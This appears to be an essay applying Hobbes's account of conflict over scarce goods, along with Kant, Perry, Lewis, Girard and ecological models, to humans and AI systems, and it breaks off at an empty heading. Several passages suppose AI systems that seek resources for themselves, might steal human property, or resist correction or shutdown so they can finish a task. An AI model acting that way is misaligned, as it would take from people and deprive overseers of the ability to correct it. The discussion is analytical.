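# Similar desires for scarce goods as a source of conflict between humans and AI

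## Hobbes's argument that people who want the same thing become enemies

Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), an English philosopher who lived through the English Civil War, argued that people without a government would live in a state of war, partly because two people become enemies when they want the same thing and cannot both have it. By the same reasoning, an artificial intelligence (AI) system that wanted energy, computing power, land or influence for itself, as people do, would become their enemy because it would want goods they already use. Having human-like desires would therefore not ensure that its interests agreed with human ones. Whether it would in fact become an enemy depends on several conditions besides the shared desire.

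### The argument of chapter 13

Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), sets out those conditions in chapter 13, on what he calls the natural condition of mankind, meaning life with no government over it. He writes in continuous prose, but the steps separate easily enough:

1. People are roughly equal in ability.
2. Equal ability gives them an equal hope of getting what they want.
3. Some of them want the same thing.
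4. They cannot both have it.
5. No common power restrains them.
6. So they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other.

Hobbes describes the shared desire and the scarcity in one sentence. Some paragraphs later, he adds the lack of a common power, by which he means an authority strong enough to make all parties keep the peace.

Hobbes grants that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but he argues that the weakest can still kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who are in the same danger. The equality he has in mind is therefore closer to equal vulnerability than to equal talent. He thinks people are also equal in prudence, because it comes from experience, which everyone gains at the same rate. He jokes that nearly everyone is content with their own share of wisdom, and that people are seldom so content unless the shares are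 equal. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, points out that Hobbes leaves science out of the comparison because very few people have it. Hobbes wanted premises that hold for people in general, even if there are a few exceptions.

Equal ability matters because it affects whether people expect to win. A man who thinks his chances are about as good as anyone's may well try to take his neighbour's field, but he would have little reason to try if he were sure of losing.

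Hobbes's argument has two separate premises, which readers often conflate. The first is that people are equal in ability and in their hope of getting what they want. The second is that two people want the same thing, which can be false even when the first is true. In the Introduction to Leviathan, Hobbes warns against assuming that people want the same things. He says that passions such as desire, fear and hope are alike in all people, but that their objects differ with constitution and upbringing. A shepherd and a pearl diver, for example, may be equal in Hobbes's sense but have nothing to quarrel over because they want different things. It is also possible for two people of very unequal strength to want the same field.

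Eleven years earlier, in *The Elements of Law* (1640), Hobbes stated the argument more carefully on one point. He wrote that many men's appetites carry them to the same end, which sometimes "can neither be enjoyed in common, nor divided". The stronger must then have it alone, and battle decides who is stronger. This version does not cover goods that people can enjoy in common, such as a view or a public road, or goods they can divide, such as a field or a store of grain. In *Leviathan* Hobbes says only that the two "cannot both enjoy" the thing, which is less precise, because two people who split a field each get something, even if it is less than they wanted. The inference to enmity is strongest for goods that nobody can share or divide, and those are a small part of what people want.

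### Competing, having opposed interests, and fighting

Hobbes's scarcity premise holds only for goods that are both rival and scarce. A good is rival if one party's use of it leaves less for others. A kilowatt-hour that heats one family's oven cannot heat another's, while any number of people can use a theorem at once. A good is scarce if there is less of it than all parties together want. Seawater is rival, since a bucket one person takes is unavailable to others, but people on a beach do not quarrel over it because there is plenty for everyone.

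Two parties who seek such a good are competing, whether or not they do so peacefully. Two families who bid for the same house are an example. A conflict of interest is a wider relation. It means that what is better for one party is worse for the other, whether or not they want the same thing and whether or not either acts on it. A man who practises the drums at night and a neighbour who wants to sleep have a conflict of interest, though they want different things. Fighting means trying to get a good by force, sabotage or seizure in a way that harms both sides, as when two households that claim the same strip of garden tear down each other's fences. Most competition does not lead to fighting. People who compete for one thing may agree about nearly everything else, like two surgeons who want the same post in a hospital that both would like to see thrive.

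In the *Elements*, Hobbes speaks of contention when two people's wills produce actions that resist one another, and of battle only when they act upon each other's persons. In *Leviathan*, even war need not involve any fighting. Hobbes compares it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War is likewise a known disposition to fight, and it lasts as long as people have no assurance to the contrary. His "enemies" are therefore people who are ready to fight and know this about each other, even if they never do fight. Wanting the same thing is not enough to make people enemies in this sense, and Hobbes gives more than one further reason why they become enemies.

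### Gain, safety and reputation

Hobbes names three principal causes of quarrel: competition, diffidence and glory. Competition, which he means more narrowly than the two families' bidding, makes people invade for gain and use violence to master other people and their cattle. Diffidence, his word for distrust, makes them invade for safety. Glory makes them invade for reputation, over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" or any other sign that someone undervalues them.

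Distrust can lead even people who do not want more to fight. A farmer may be content with his own field, but he knows that others may join forces to take his crop, and perhaps his life or liberty. If he waits, they can strike first. Hobbes argues that the most reasonable way for him to secure himself is "anticipation", which means mastering as many people as he can, by force or trickery, until he sees no other power great enough to endanger him. His neighbours can reason the same way about him, and his precautions give them grounds to do so. Hobbes adds that some people take pleasure in conquest beyond what their security requires. Because of them, those who would gladly live "at ease within modest bounds" could not last long by only defending themselves.

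The farmer in this story doesn't want anything his neighbours have, only that they not attack him. Scarcity matters indirectly, because somebody might want his field.

Hobbes's reasoning rests on a view of power. He wrote in the *Elements* that because one man's power resists and hinders another's, power is simply "the excess of the power of one above that of another", and equal powers destroy one another. If that is right, nobody can gain power unless somebody else loses it, however rich the world becomes. He did not repeat the sentence in *Leviathan*, where he defined a man's power as his "present means to obtain some future apparent good", a definition under which everyone's power could grow at once.

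The political theorist James Read (1991), in *Thomas Hobbes*, tries to explain the discrepancy by examining each of the three causes. Glory is zero-sum by definition, because Hobbes defines it in the *Elements* as a sense of one's own power above a rival's. It is a positional good, meaning that its worth lies in having more of it than others, and influence may be one too. Gain is different because people can grow wealthier together, and Hobbes himself complains that the natural condition has no place for farming, navigation or industry. Safety is even less zero-sum, since if both sides really want peace, making one safer also makes the other safer. Read concludes that nothing in the basic aims Hobbes ascribes to people requires one person to gain power by reducing another's, but that without trust they have to act as if it did. People can also come into conflict because of their methods,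 even when their aims are compatible. Two people may both want leisure, which both could have, but if one gets his by enslaving the other, the other loses by it.

### How much depends on scarcity

From the 1960s on, philosophers tried to rebuild Hobbes's argument with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, survey the attempts and add their own. David Gauthier took the natural condition to be a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gets the following sums:

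| | The other keeps the peace | The other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Player keeps the peace** | $2 | $0 |
| **Player attacks** | $3 | $1 |

Each player earns a dollar more by attacking, whatever the other does. Two players who care only about their own money therefore both attack, and each ends with $1 instead of the $2 they would have had in peace. An attacker gains at the other's expense, and fighting also reduces the total. The pair hold $4 if neither attacks, $3 if one does and $2 if both do.

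Schaefer and Sohn object that everyone in this game prefers conquest to peace, whereas Hobbes says that some people do not. Fear also plays no part in the game, since a player would attack even if he were certain that the other would not. Gregory Kavka repeated the game so that players have reputations to protect. But if everyone knows which round is the last, players do better by attacking in that round, and therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. Jean Hampton let the game run without a fixed end, which allows patient players to keep the peace. Hampton then has to blame war on short-sighted people who mistake the kind of game they are in. Hoekstra doubts that such cooperation would start in Hobbes's natural condition, because it grows out of early meetings at low risk, and the first meeting there may be a matter of killing or being killed.

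Later models centre on distrust. Michael Moehler used an assurance game, in which each player wants peace if the other keeps it, and attacks only when unsure that the other will. But mutual peace is also a stable outcome of this game, so war does not follow from the premises. In Hun Chung's model, players are unsure whether they face a modest person or a "dominator", who enjoys conquest. Chung derived war by assuming either that dominators are reasonably numerous or that people put an almost unlimited value on their own lives. In Peter Vanderschraaf's computer simulations, any share of dominators, however tiny, tipped the population towards war, but peace held without them.

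Schaefer and Sohn want war without dominators, because Hobbes reaches it in chapter 13 before he mentions such people. They keep the sums in the table and change what the players care about. A modest player's satisfaction is his own money minus α times the gap between his sum and the other's, so that a larger α means a stronger dislike of inequality in either direction. Nobody can see anyone else's α. If *p* is the chance that the other keeps the peace, a modest player does at least as well by keeping it too when

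2*p* − 3α(1 − *p*) ≥ 3(1 − α)*p* + (1 − *p*),

which for positive α simplifies to *p* ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6α). A player with α = 1 needs a chance of two in three that the other is peaceful. One with α = 1/3 needs certainty, and anyone below 1/3 attacks in any case.

A worked example shows how distrust can lead everyone to attack. Suppose α varies evenly across the population from 0 to 1, so that there are no dominators. The third of people with α below 1/3 will attack, so the chance of meeting a peaceful stranger is at most two in three. Everyone else with α below 1 needs better odds than that, so they attack too, and no peace is left. If α instead varies evenly from 0 to 10, the same formula allows a stable outcome in which about 96% of people keep the peace, though general war also remains possible. Whether peace collapses therefore depends on how many people are only barely modest, and Schaefer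 and Sohn acknowledge that they need some assumptions about the population to derive war.

Multiplying every sum in the table by ten does not change the condition on *p*, because both sides of the inequality grow tenfold. In this model, then, greater abundance does not bring peace as long as an attacker can still take the other's share. Scarcity gives people a reason to take from one another, but the modest ones attack because they are uncertain about each other.

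Abizadeh (2011), in *Hobbes on the Causes of War*, gives material scarcity an even smaller role. On his reading, Hobbesian war arises because people are fearful, easily led and quick to take offence, and not primarily because resources are short or because people are selfish or put survival before everything else. The primary source of war is disagreement, since people read contempt into it, and even trivial slights to their glory can inflame them beyond reason. To prevent war, a sovereign therefore has to settle the meaning of controversial words and limit public disagreement.

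Some of Hobbes's text supports this reading. He lists differences of opinion among the things people fight over, and in his account of glory a man who feels undervalued will go as far as destroying the person who slighted him. But the order of chapter 13 is evidence against treating scarcity as minor. Hobbes puts the desire for the same thing first, and says the end for which people fight is "principally their own conservation". For this reason, Read denies that glory is the main motive, and suspects that Hobbes was prescribing as well as describing when he ranked self-preservation above glory.

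In the *Elements* Hobbes blamed vanity, comparison and appetite for provoking people who would otherwise be content with equality. He seems to have weighted these causes differently later. According to *Glory and the Evolution of Hobbes's Disagreement Theory of War*, he gave up in *Leviathan* the idea that war is rooted mainly in vainglorious people bent on domination, and his later argument from glory developed from the older one about comparison. Hoekstra sees less need to choose among the causes. Earlier writers had taken human beings to be basically competitive, timorous or proud, and Hobbes could show each of them that conflict would follow on their own view, so he had more causes than his argument needed. This seems the best reading of the chapter, and it means that a scarce good can be enough to start a quarrel, but people with plenty could still quarrel out of fear or pride.

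### Taking the premises away one at a time

A shepherd and a pearl diver want different things, so they do not compete for what they ultimately want, although they may still need the same boat or spring to get it. Their different desires remove competition over final goals, which falls under Hobbes's first cause of quarrel. The other two causes remain, because the shepherd and the diver can still fear or insult each other.

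Hoekstra notes that Hobbes expects people to fight as soon as they feel insulted, even if they could gather without hostile competition for scarce goods. Arguably, higher status than others remains scarce even when material goods are abundant.

If two parties are not roughly equal, the weaker has less reason to hope that it will get what both want. If it has no reason to hope, it may yield without a fight, even though their interests still conflict. But in the *Elements*, Hobbes describes vain men who hope for superiority over their fellows even when they are inferior in power. Such a man may attack when someone who judged the odds accurately would not, so the argument depends more on hope than on the equality that is meant to support it.

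With a common power in place, two claimants to a field can go to court. They compete and their interests conflict as much as before, but neither has to master the other to be safe. Some distrust remains, and Hobbes points out that people lock their doors at night, and their chests even in their own houses, though they know that there are laws and armed officers to enforce them. The lack of a common power does not always make people miserable. Kings have no authority above them, and Hobbes compares them to gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But their subjects go on working, and he concedes that the kings' hostility does not cause the misery that individuals suffer without a government.

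The case for anticipation also requires that striking first be safer than waiting, a premise Hobbes does not list. If the farmer had a wall that no number of neighbours could break, or were sure he could still do them great harm after they attacked, it would be safer to stay at home. If he could trust them to keep to an agreed boundary, he could offer them part of the field. He cannot trust them in Hobbes's natural condition, because nothing there makes them keep their word.

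### The same questions about AI

Hobbes's example of kings is a useful precedent because it applies to states an argument he had made about individuals. The three causes of quarrel in *Leviathan* are mainly passions, and it is not obvious that states have passions. *Are Hobbesian States as Passionate as Hobbesian Individuals?* (2023) addresses this difficulty, which also arises for AI systems. If Abizadeh is right about the main cause of war, an AI system with no pride to wound would lack that cause, but its lack of pride would not matter if scarcity and distrust are enough to cause conflict. People could also start the distrust by moving first against a system they feared, which would give it a reason to resist.

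It is also unclear whether Hobbes's premises hold for humans and AI. An AI system might want electricity or land for itself, or it might only use what people want it to use on their behalf. Hobbes's sentence about two parties who desire the same thing fits the first case far better. The goods may not be scarce, and some scarce goods can be divided. Rough equality is doubtful too, since a system could be much weaker or much stronger than the people around it. A weaker system might, however, make up for its weakness through secrecy or allies, like Hobbes's weakest man.

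Courts and governments already act as a common power over the people and companies that run AI systems, but it is less clear whether they could restrain a system that acted for itself. According to Hobbes, the passions that incline people to peace are the fear of death, the desire for the things that make life comfortable and the hope of getting them by work. An authority that keeps the peace by threatening people with death and protecting what they work for would need to know which of these passions, if any, an AI system has.

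## What it means for two agents to want the same thing

Hobbes's phrase about two people who "desire the same thing" can describe quite different situations. Two sisters want the same thing if each wants to own their late father's house, and they may end up in court over it. They also want the same thing if both want the house to stay standing, but then they will probably agree to pay for a new roof. The desire to own the house is self-regarding, meaning that each sister wants to get something herself. The desire for it to stay standing is a shared-outcome desire, which is for a state of the world that is the same whoever has the desire. An AI system with human-like desires could have either sort.

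### Francis I, Charles V and Milan

The philosopher Immanuel Kant illustrated the difference with a joke about two rulers in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). King Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V both claimed Milan and fought wars over it. Kant quoted Francis's supposed pledge, "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also", and added in brackets that what they both wished for was Milan.

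If the pledge expresses a desire for a shared outcome, it is generous, because Charles wants to have Milan and Francis wants him to have it. The joke depends on the other reading, in which each man wants to have Milan himself. Both men would state their wish in the same words, but the two wishes cannot both come true.

Kant was arguing against people who thought the desire for happiness could serve as a moral law because everybody has it. He replied that this desire gives people no common object, since each wants his own welfare. One man's welfare may happen to fit with the aims of others who are equally selfish, but Kant thought this far too little to base a law on. Earlier in the book, he imagines that all rational beings agree completely on what pleases and pains them, and even on how to get pleasure and avoid pain. He says this agreement would still be contingent, so it could not be a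 law either. Similarly, if the self-regarding desires of a human and an AI system happened not to clash, a shortage could still set them at odds.

Kant goes too far when he writes that "the greatest opposition" would follow if everyone made his own happiness a law. Francis and Charles were opposed over Milan because only one of them could hold it, but if both had wanted to learn Italian, neither would have deprived the other of anything. Self-regarding desires lead to a conflict of interest only when the good is rival and there is too little of it.

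### Desires about oneself

Kant's joke depends on the word "I", which philosophers analysed more exactly in the 1970s. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper whose torn sack was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped to straighten the sack in his own cart. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but his behaviour changed only when he came to believe "I am making a mess". He argues that no description can replace the word "I" in explaining why he stopped. Even the belief "John Perry is making a mess" would have stopped him only if he also believed that he was John Perry.

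Perry concludes that we should distinguish what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are all in the same state, and we can expect each to look into his own cart. Yet they believe different things, because each belief is about a different person. More than forty years later, in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) restated what he had meant and still held that some words, such as "I", are indispensable.

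Perry was writing about belief, but his distinction also applies to desire. Francis and Charles are in the same mental state, which helps to explain why each sends an army to Milan. But they want different outcomes, because each wants the city for himself.

David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, extended the point to desire. He treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things could be. Anyone who wants a disease to disappear wants to live in a world without it, and in any given world that wish is granted to everyone or to no one. Wanting to be "healthy, wealthy, and wise" is different, because some people in a world can be wealthy while others are not. Lewis therefore proposes that a desire is always for a property that the person wants to have. We can use his account to classify a desire as one for a shared outcome if the property must belong to everyone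 in a world or to no one, and as self-regarding if some people can have the property while others lack it.

Lewis imagines two gods who know everything about their world to show that self-regarding desires go beyond desires about how the world should be. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Both want exactly this world, but neither much minds which god he is. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have a new desire without wanting any further proposition to be true. If both came to want to be that god, they would still agree on every detail of how the world should be, but one of them would have to be disappointed.

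Perry and Lewis would disagree about whether Francis and Charles want the same thing. Lewis discusses a madman called Heimson, who believes that he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head may match Hume's in every relevant way, so Lewis says that the two men believe the same thing, although Hume is right and Heimson is wrong. On this view, the two rulers also want the same thing, to have Milan. On Perry's view, they are in the same mental state but want different things. This disagreement doesn't affect the explanation of the war, since both views allow two minds to match perfectly while their desires cannot both be satisfied.

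A self-regarding desire need not be selfish. A scientist who wants to be the one who cures a disease has a self-regarding desire, though her success would do a great deal of good. She may also want the disease cured no matter who does it, and most people have a similar mix of desires. If a colleague finds the cure first, her first desire is frustrated and her second is satisfied. Lewis compares a saintly crusader, who would like to live in a world without avoidable misery, with a snob who would like to live in a better part of town. Both want to be in a better place, but everyone else also gets to live in the crusader's, while the snob's has a limited number of houses.

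### Four combinations of desires

Two parties' desires can meet in at least four ways, and only some of these make them compete.

| Case | Example | Do they compete? | Do their interests conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Same self-regarding desire** | Francis and Charles each want to have Milan | Yes, if the good is rival and scarce | Yes, over that good |
| **Same shared-outcome desire** | Two doctors want a disease to disappear | Not for the outcome | Not over the outcome, though perhaps over who does the work |
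| **Different ends that need the same means** | A shepherd and a pearl diver need the same boat | Yes, if the means are rival and scarce | Yes, over the means |
| **Complementary desires** | One person eats only the white of an egg and the other only the yolk | No | Not over how to divide the egg |

The table does not show whether two agents will fight. Francis and Charles could have settled their claims by marriage or purchase, and the two doctors could still fight over a laboratory.

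The shepherd and the diver want the boat only as a means, so their desires for it are instrumental. Much writing on AI risk concerns this case. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes the instrumental convergence thesis, that AI systems with many different goals are likely to seek resources and self-preservation because these are useful for almost any goal. The paper adds that a power-seeking system would want property that humans hold and might try to steal it. Such a system need not share people's ultimate goals, so giving it different ones would not end the competition.

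The second row is safer than it looks only if the two parties want exactly the same outcome. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses what happens when they want nearly the same one. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They agree on most ordinary questions, such as whether to relieve a famine. But with unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, and the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Each would be appalled by the other's success, even though neither wants anything for himself.

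Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a future shaped by values slightly different from ours could lose almost everything we care about. Carlsmith asks why this argument would not also apply between one human and another. He does not conclude that it does, and he thinks many people would use great power far better than an AI system with arbitrary goals. Readers discussing the essay on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people's concerns overlap a great deal in ordinary life. For example, almost nobody wants the oxygen removed from the atmosphere. Small differences between shared-outcome desires therefore matter most when one party has the power to pursue its desire to the limit.

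### What copying a human desire would copy

Suppose engineers could copy a woman's desire for land into an AI system. They might copy the state of mind in which she thinks "I want that land". The word "I" would then refer to the system, and there would be two claimants to the land. Or they might copy the outcome that would satisfy her, which is that she has the land. The system would then want her to have it, and its desire would differ in form from hers.

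Engineers who design systems to learn from human behaviour have to choose whether a system should want what a person wants for itself or want that person to have it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) discusses inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches a person act and infers their reward function, the rule that scores how well things are going for that person. If a robot inferred from its owner's morning routine that she wants coffee, and adopted her reward function as its own, it would start wanting coffee for itself, when she wants it to bring her some.

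One proposal is to give the robot the fixed aim of maximising the human's reward. The two are then players in a game who always receive the same payoff, but only the human knows at the start what determines it. In one example, the payoff is θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot has to estimate. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, and making 90 paperclips is worth 90θ. The robot should make only paperclips if its best estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples if it is below 4/9, and both if it is in between. It can still disappoint the human by guessing wrong, but it gains nothing from doing so because their payoffs are the same.

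Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this robot with the employee in economic theory, whose interests diverge from the employer's because he has desires of his own. In their model, the robot falls short only because it doesn't know enough about what the human wants. A system with self-regarding desires copied from humans would be more like the employee, and learning more about the human would not remove the conflict.

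Carlsmith notes that many people want pleasure, status and flourishing for themselves, and then for their families and communities. Complete egoists, he observes, are not aligned with each other, since Bob wants things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally. A machine with a copy of Bob's desires would be a third egoist, wanting things for itself. A system built on the coffee principle would avoid this, but if it served only Bob, it would take his side against Sally. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity has no coherent objective of its own to copy. If that is right, engineers can't simply have the system serve humanity's desires instead.

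Training may or may not give AI systems desires like these. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that human-like reasoning does not imply a human-like desire for power. But if a system did acquire human desires in their usual form, sharing those desires would not by itself make it agree with anyone about who should get a scarce good.

### How much concern for others changes

An obvious objection is that people also care about others, so an AI system that copied human desires would copy that care. In the LessWrong discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one participant argued that people generally care about each other for each other's sake. He guessed that about 1% of people deal with others purely by calculation, and expected a catastrophe if 90% did. Another participant replied that people are mostly selfish, counting concern for family and friends as part of selfishness, and that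 it is mainly law and trade that make them useful to strangers.

A small calculation shows how much care would be enough. Suppose that a human and an AI system have ten units of some good to divide. Each prefers the division that maximises

ln(own share) + *w* · ln(other's share),

where *w* is the weight it gives to the other. The natural logarithm, ln, makes each further unit worth less than the one before. If an agent's own share is *x*, a little more is worth 1/*x* to it, and taking that little from the other costs it *w*/(10 − *x*). At the best division the two are equal, which gives

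*x* = 10/(1 + *w*).

| Weight *w* | Each agent wants | Total claims | Claims beyond the ten units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | Nearly 10 | Nearly 20 | Nearly 10 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 16 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

The conflict shrinks steadily as each agent cares more about the other's share, but it disappears only when each values the other's share as much as its own. If each gives the other's share a quarter of the weight it gives its own (*w* = 0.25), each claims eight of the ten units and leaves two for the other, so their claims still exceed the supply by six.

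Two agents' claims can fit together even if their weights differ. If the human's weight is *w*₁ and the system's is *w*₂, their claims add up to exactly ten units when *w*₁*w*₂ = 1. For example, a person with a weight of 0.25 wants eight units, and a system with a weight of 4 wants the remaining two. Two agents with the same weight meet this condition only if both weights are 1. A system that copied the ordinary person's weight of 0.25 would also want eight units, so it would come into more conflict with her over this good than the more considerate system would.

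The calculation treats the ten units as fixed and covers only what each would prefer, not whether the two would fight over the excess or compromise. The second participant's point about law and trade and the first participant's worry about people who lie and steal whenever they can get away with it are both relevant to that question. Even a weak concern for others may change how people compete when it does little to stop them competing.

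*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a similar weight in a more elaborate model. Each AI system gives the human payoff a certain weight, and a threshold determines whether that weight protects the human share. If even one system with resources is at or below the threshold for a given human share, the share falls to that level or lower within a finite time. The threshold is lower where an extra unit would be worth more to humans, so slight concern can do more for people who have very little. The paper also notes that humans may want control over an AI system, meaning the ability to correct it, and that a system that values its own goal has a reason to resist correction. Increasing the supply of a good would not settle that conflict.

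### Whom copied benevolence would cover

People usually care more about their children than about their neighbours, and more about their neighbours than about strangers abroad. In "I want my family to do well", "my" refers to whoever has the desire, just as "I" does in "I want that land". An AI system that copied this desire would favour whatever counted as its own family, which might be copies of itself, other systems with the same training, or the company that made it.

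An example with three parties shows the difference. Suppose two AI systems and a human have ten units to share, and each system weighs its own share at 1, its family's at 1 and a stranger's at 0.25. With logarithms as before, each system wants to divide the good in proportion to these weights. If the systems regard each other as family and the human as a stranger, both want 4.4 units for each system and 1.1 for the human. They agree completely and would be natural allies against her. If each system keeps the same weights but regards the human as family and the other system as a stranger, each wants the human to have 4.4 units.

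Engineers might try to avoid the problem by naming the beneficiaries, so that the system cares about human beings whether or not they are its own kin. Its benevolence would then be a shared-outcome desire, one that people could also have. People sometimes have such desires, as when someone donates to a hospital in a country he will never visit. Kant, however, writes that although sympathetic people feel a want for the happiness of others, we cannot assume that every rational being has it. If he is right, a system could become as intelligent as a human without any such concern.

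*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* describes another way the copy can go wrong. In training, a system may learn to care about a measurable proxy for the human payoff, like a nurse who cares about patients' charts and not their health. In the paper's model, this system reaches the same agreement as one that cares about the human payoff itself but gives it the same weight or less. Measuring how strongly a system seems to care could therefore overstate how much humans would get from it.

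Even several systems that care about humans might not provide enough care between them. According to the same paper, one system's gift to humans benefits every other system that cares about them. Each system may then leave the giving to the others, just as each of the two sisters might hope the other will pay for the roof.

### When desires overlap only in part

Two parties rarely want exactly the same range of goods. People need food, water and air, and computers need electricity and chips, but people also use electricity, and both need land to put things on. Ecologists have a simple model of rivalry between species whose needs overlap in part. The mathematicians Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed it independently in the 1920s and 1930s. If *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of two populations, they change over time according to

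d*N*₁/d*t* = *r*₁*N*₁(*K*₁ − *N*₁ − *a*₁₂*N*₂)/*K*₁

d*N*₂/d*t* = *r*₂*N*₂(*K*₂ − *N*₂ − *a*₂₁*N*₁)/*K*₂.

Here *r* is how fast a species grows when there is plenty of room, and *K* is its carrying capacity, the number its environment can support when the other species is absent. The competition coefficient *a*₁₂ measures how much an additional member of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, compared with an additional member of species 1. A value of 0.5 means that adding two members of species 2 slows species 1 as much as adding one member of species 1. The coefficient *a*₂₁ measures the effect of species 1 on species 2 in the same way.

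Both species survive, and return to the same balance after a disturbance, if

*a*₁₂ < *K*₁/*K*₂ and *a*₂₁ < *K*₂/*K*₁.

With equal carrying capacities, two species can coexist stably only if both competition coefficients are below 1, meaning that each species limits its own growth more than the other's. If each could number 100 alone and both coefficients are 0.5, each settles at about 67. If both coefficients are 0.9, each settles at about 53, so the two live almost like a single species in one habitat.

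Species with closer niches compete harder because their members consume more of the same resources. A niche here is the range of resources that a species uses. Suppose one species of bird eats small and medium seeds in equal parts and another eats medium and large seeds in equal parts, so that they share half their diets. A common way to estimate the competition coefficient is to multiply the two species' shares for each food, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squares of one species' own shares. For these birds that gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The result would be 1 if the diets were identical and 0 if they had no seeds in common.

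Close overlap also makes small advantages matter more. If species 2 has a carrying capacity of 120 instead of 100, both species survive when the coefficients are 0.5, with populations of about 53 and 93. When the coefficients are 0.9, species 1 dies out, because 0.9 is more than 100/120. This can happen without the two species ever meeting, as long as species 2 keeps eating the seeds that species 1 needs. A party can therefore lose everything through competition without any fighting.

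If people and AI systems behaved like these birds, the safest systems would be the ones that needed the least of what people need. But birds of different species do not make agreements about seeds, and the equations leave out bargaining and trade. They also do not let either species choose to eat less for the other's sake. Farmers can increase the number of people that land supports, whereas the model fixes *K* in advance. Because the coefficients are zero or more, the model also excludes cases in which one party helps the other, as bees help the plants they feed on. The model therefore describes parties who only consume, and it is a poor guide to parties who can also produce things for each other.

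### Desires that people copy from one another

Unlike the birds' diets, which are fixed, people's desires change in response to other people. The French thinker René Girard (1923–2015) held that this makes people's desires converge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *René Girard*, he thought that most writers on imitation had neglected the imitation of desire. We learn by imitating what others do, but we also imitate what they want. For example, a child may ignore a toy until another child picks it up. People who imitate each other's desires may end up reaching for the same objects and become rivals.

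Girard's claim is stronger than Hobbes's premise that some people happen to want the same thing. Girard holds that one person wants an object partly because the other wants it. More goods might then do little to bring peace, since a child who wants the toy in another child's hands often has no interest in a second, identical one. Imitation could also turn complementary desires into rival ones, if the person who liked only the white of the egg began to want the yolk because somebody else enjoyed it. An AI system that learned its desires by imitating people might likewise come to want the things people want, even if it did not need them to function.

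*The promise of mimetic theory as an interdisciplinary paradigm for Christian scholars*, a sympathetic account of Girard's thesis, limits it to desires beyond the appetites and affections that we share with other animals. A thirsty man does not need to imitate anyone to want water. Imitation also creates rivals only when people want the object for themselves and it is scarce. Someone who takes up mathematics because she admires a mathematician does not deprive him of any theorems, and someone who copies a doctor's wish to see a disease disappear becomes his ally.

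Jacques Godbout, quoted in First Things' *Girard's limits*, objects that Girard leaves no room for love. His example is the biblical judgment of Solomon, in which two women each claim to be the mother of the same baby. Solomon proposes to cut the child in two. One woman begs him to give it to her rival alive, while the other accepts the division, and he awards the child to the woman who gave up her claim. Girard admired her for breaking out of the rivalry. Godbout replies that Solomon's test could work only because he was counting on love to be stronger than rivalry, so Girard's theory fails for the woman who gave up her claim, and the story depends on her.

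The objection shows that imitation and rivalry do not account for everything people want. The true mother has a self-regarding desire to keep her son and a shared-outcome desire that he live, and she drops the first when it threatens the second. Until Solomon called for a sword, the other woman's desire to have the child would have looked just like the mother's. One story cannot show how often people behave like the true mother, though, and Girard could answer that the other woman behaves exactly as he would expect.

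## Whether AI systems would want these goods for themselves

Hobbes's argument applies only to parties that seek the good in question. Using electricity doesn't show that an AI system wants it, since a kettle uses electricity without wanting it. But an AI system could come to seek a good for quite different reasons.

### Three ways to seek a resource

An AI system could seek a scarce good because someone told it to, as when a factory owner has it buy electricity at the lowest price. It could also seek the good without being told to, because the good would help with its task. For example, a system that has to prove a theorem by Friday might take over some idle processors to work faster. Or it could want the good for itself, as people do, in which case it would want processors even if it had no task.

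| Why the system seeks the good | Whose desire it is | What would end the demand |
|---|---|---|
| **On instructions** | The user's | New instructions |
| **As a means** | The system's, while it has the task | Finishing the task, or finding another way to do it |
| **For itself** | The system's own | Having enough, if any amount is enough |

An AI system that buys electricity for a factory on its owner's instructions does not become a new party to a conflict over that electricity. If a hospital needs the same electricity, the conflict is between the hospital and the factory's owner, who can both go to court. The system may make the owner a stronger competitor, as a good lawyer would. The demand for electricity to run the system is a derived demand, because the data centre buys that electricity only to produce what people will pay for.

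Hobbes's argument can apply to a system that wants a good only as a means, although his phrase about desiring the same thing seems to require one that wants the good for its own sake. Power in his sense is a means to other goods, so the people he describes want much of what they fight over as a means. A system that takes processors to prove a theorem competes for them just as much as one that likes having them. The first system is easier to satisfy, though, because it has no further use for the processors once it has the proof, and someone could also give it the proof directly.

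Distrust, Hobbes's second cause of quarrel, needs a party with something to lose. The farmer strikes first because he fears for his crop and his life. A system with a task also has something to lose, since it can't finish if someone switches it off. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead." A system asked only to fetch coffee could therefore have grounds for distrust without any human-like fear of death.

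### Drives that come from natural selection

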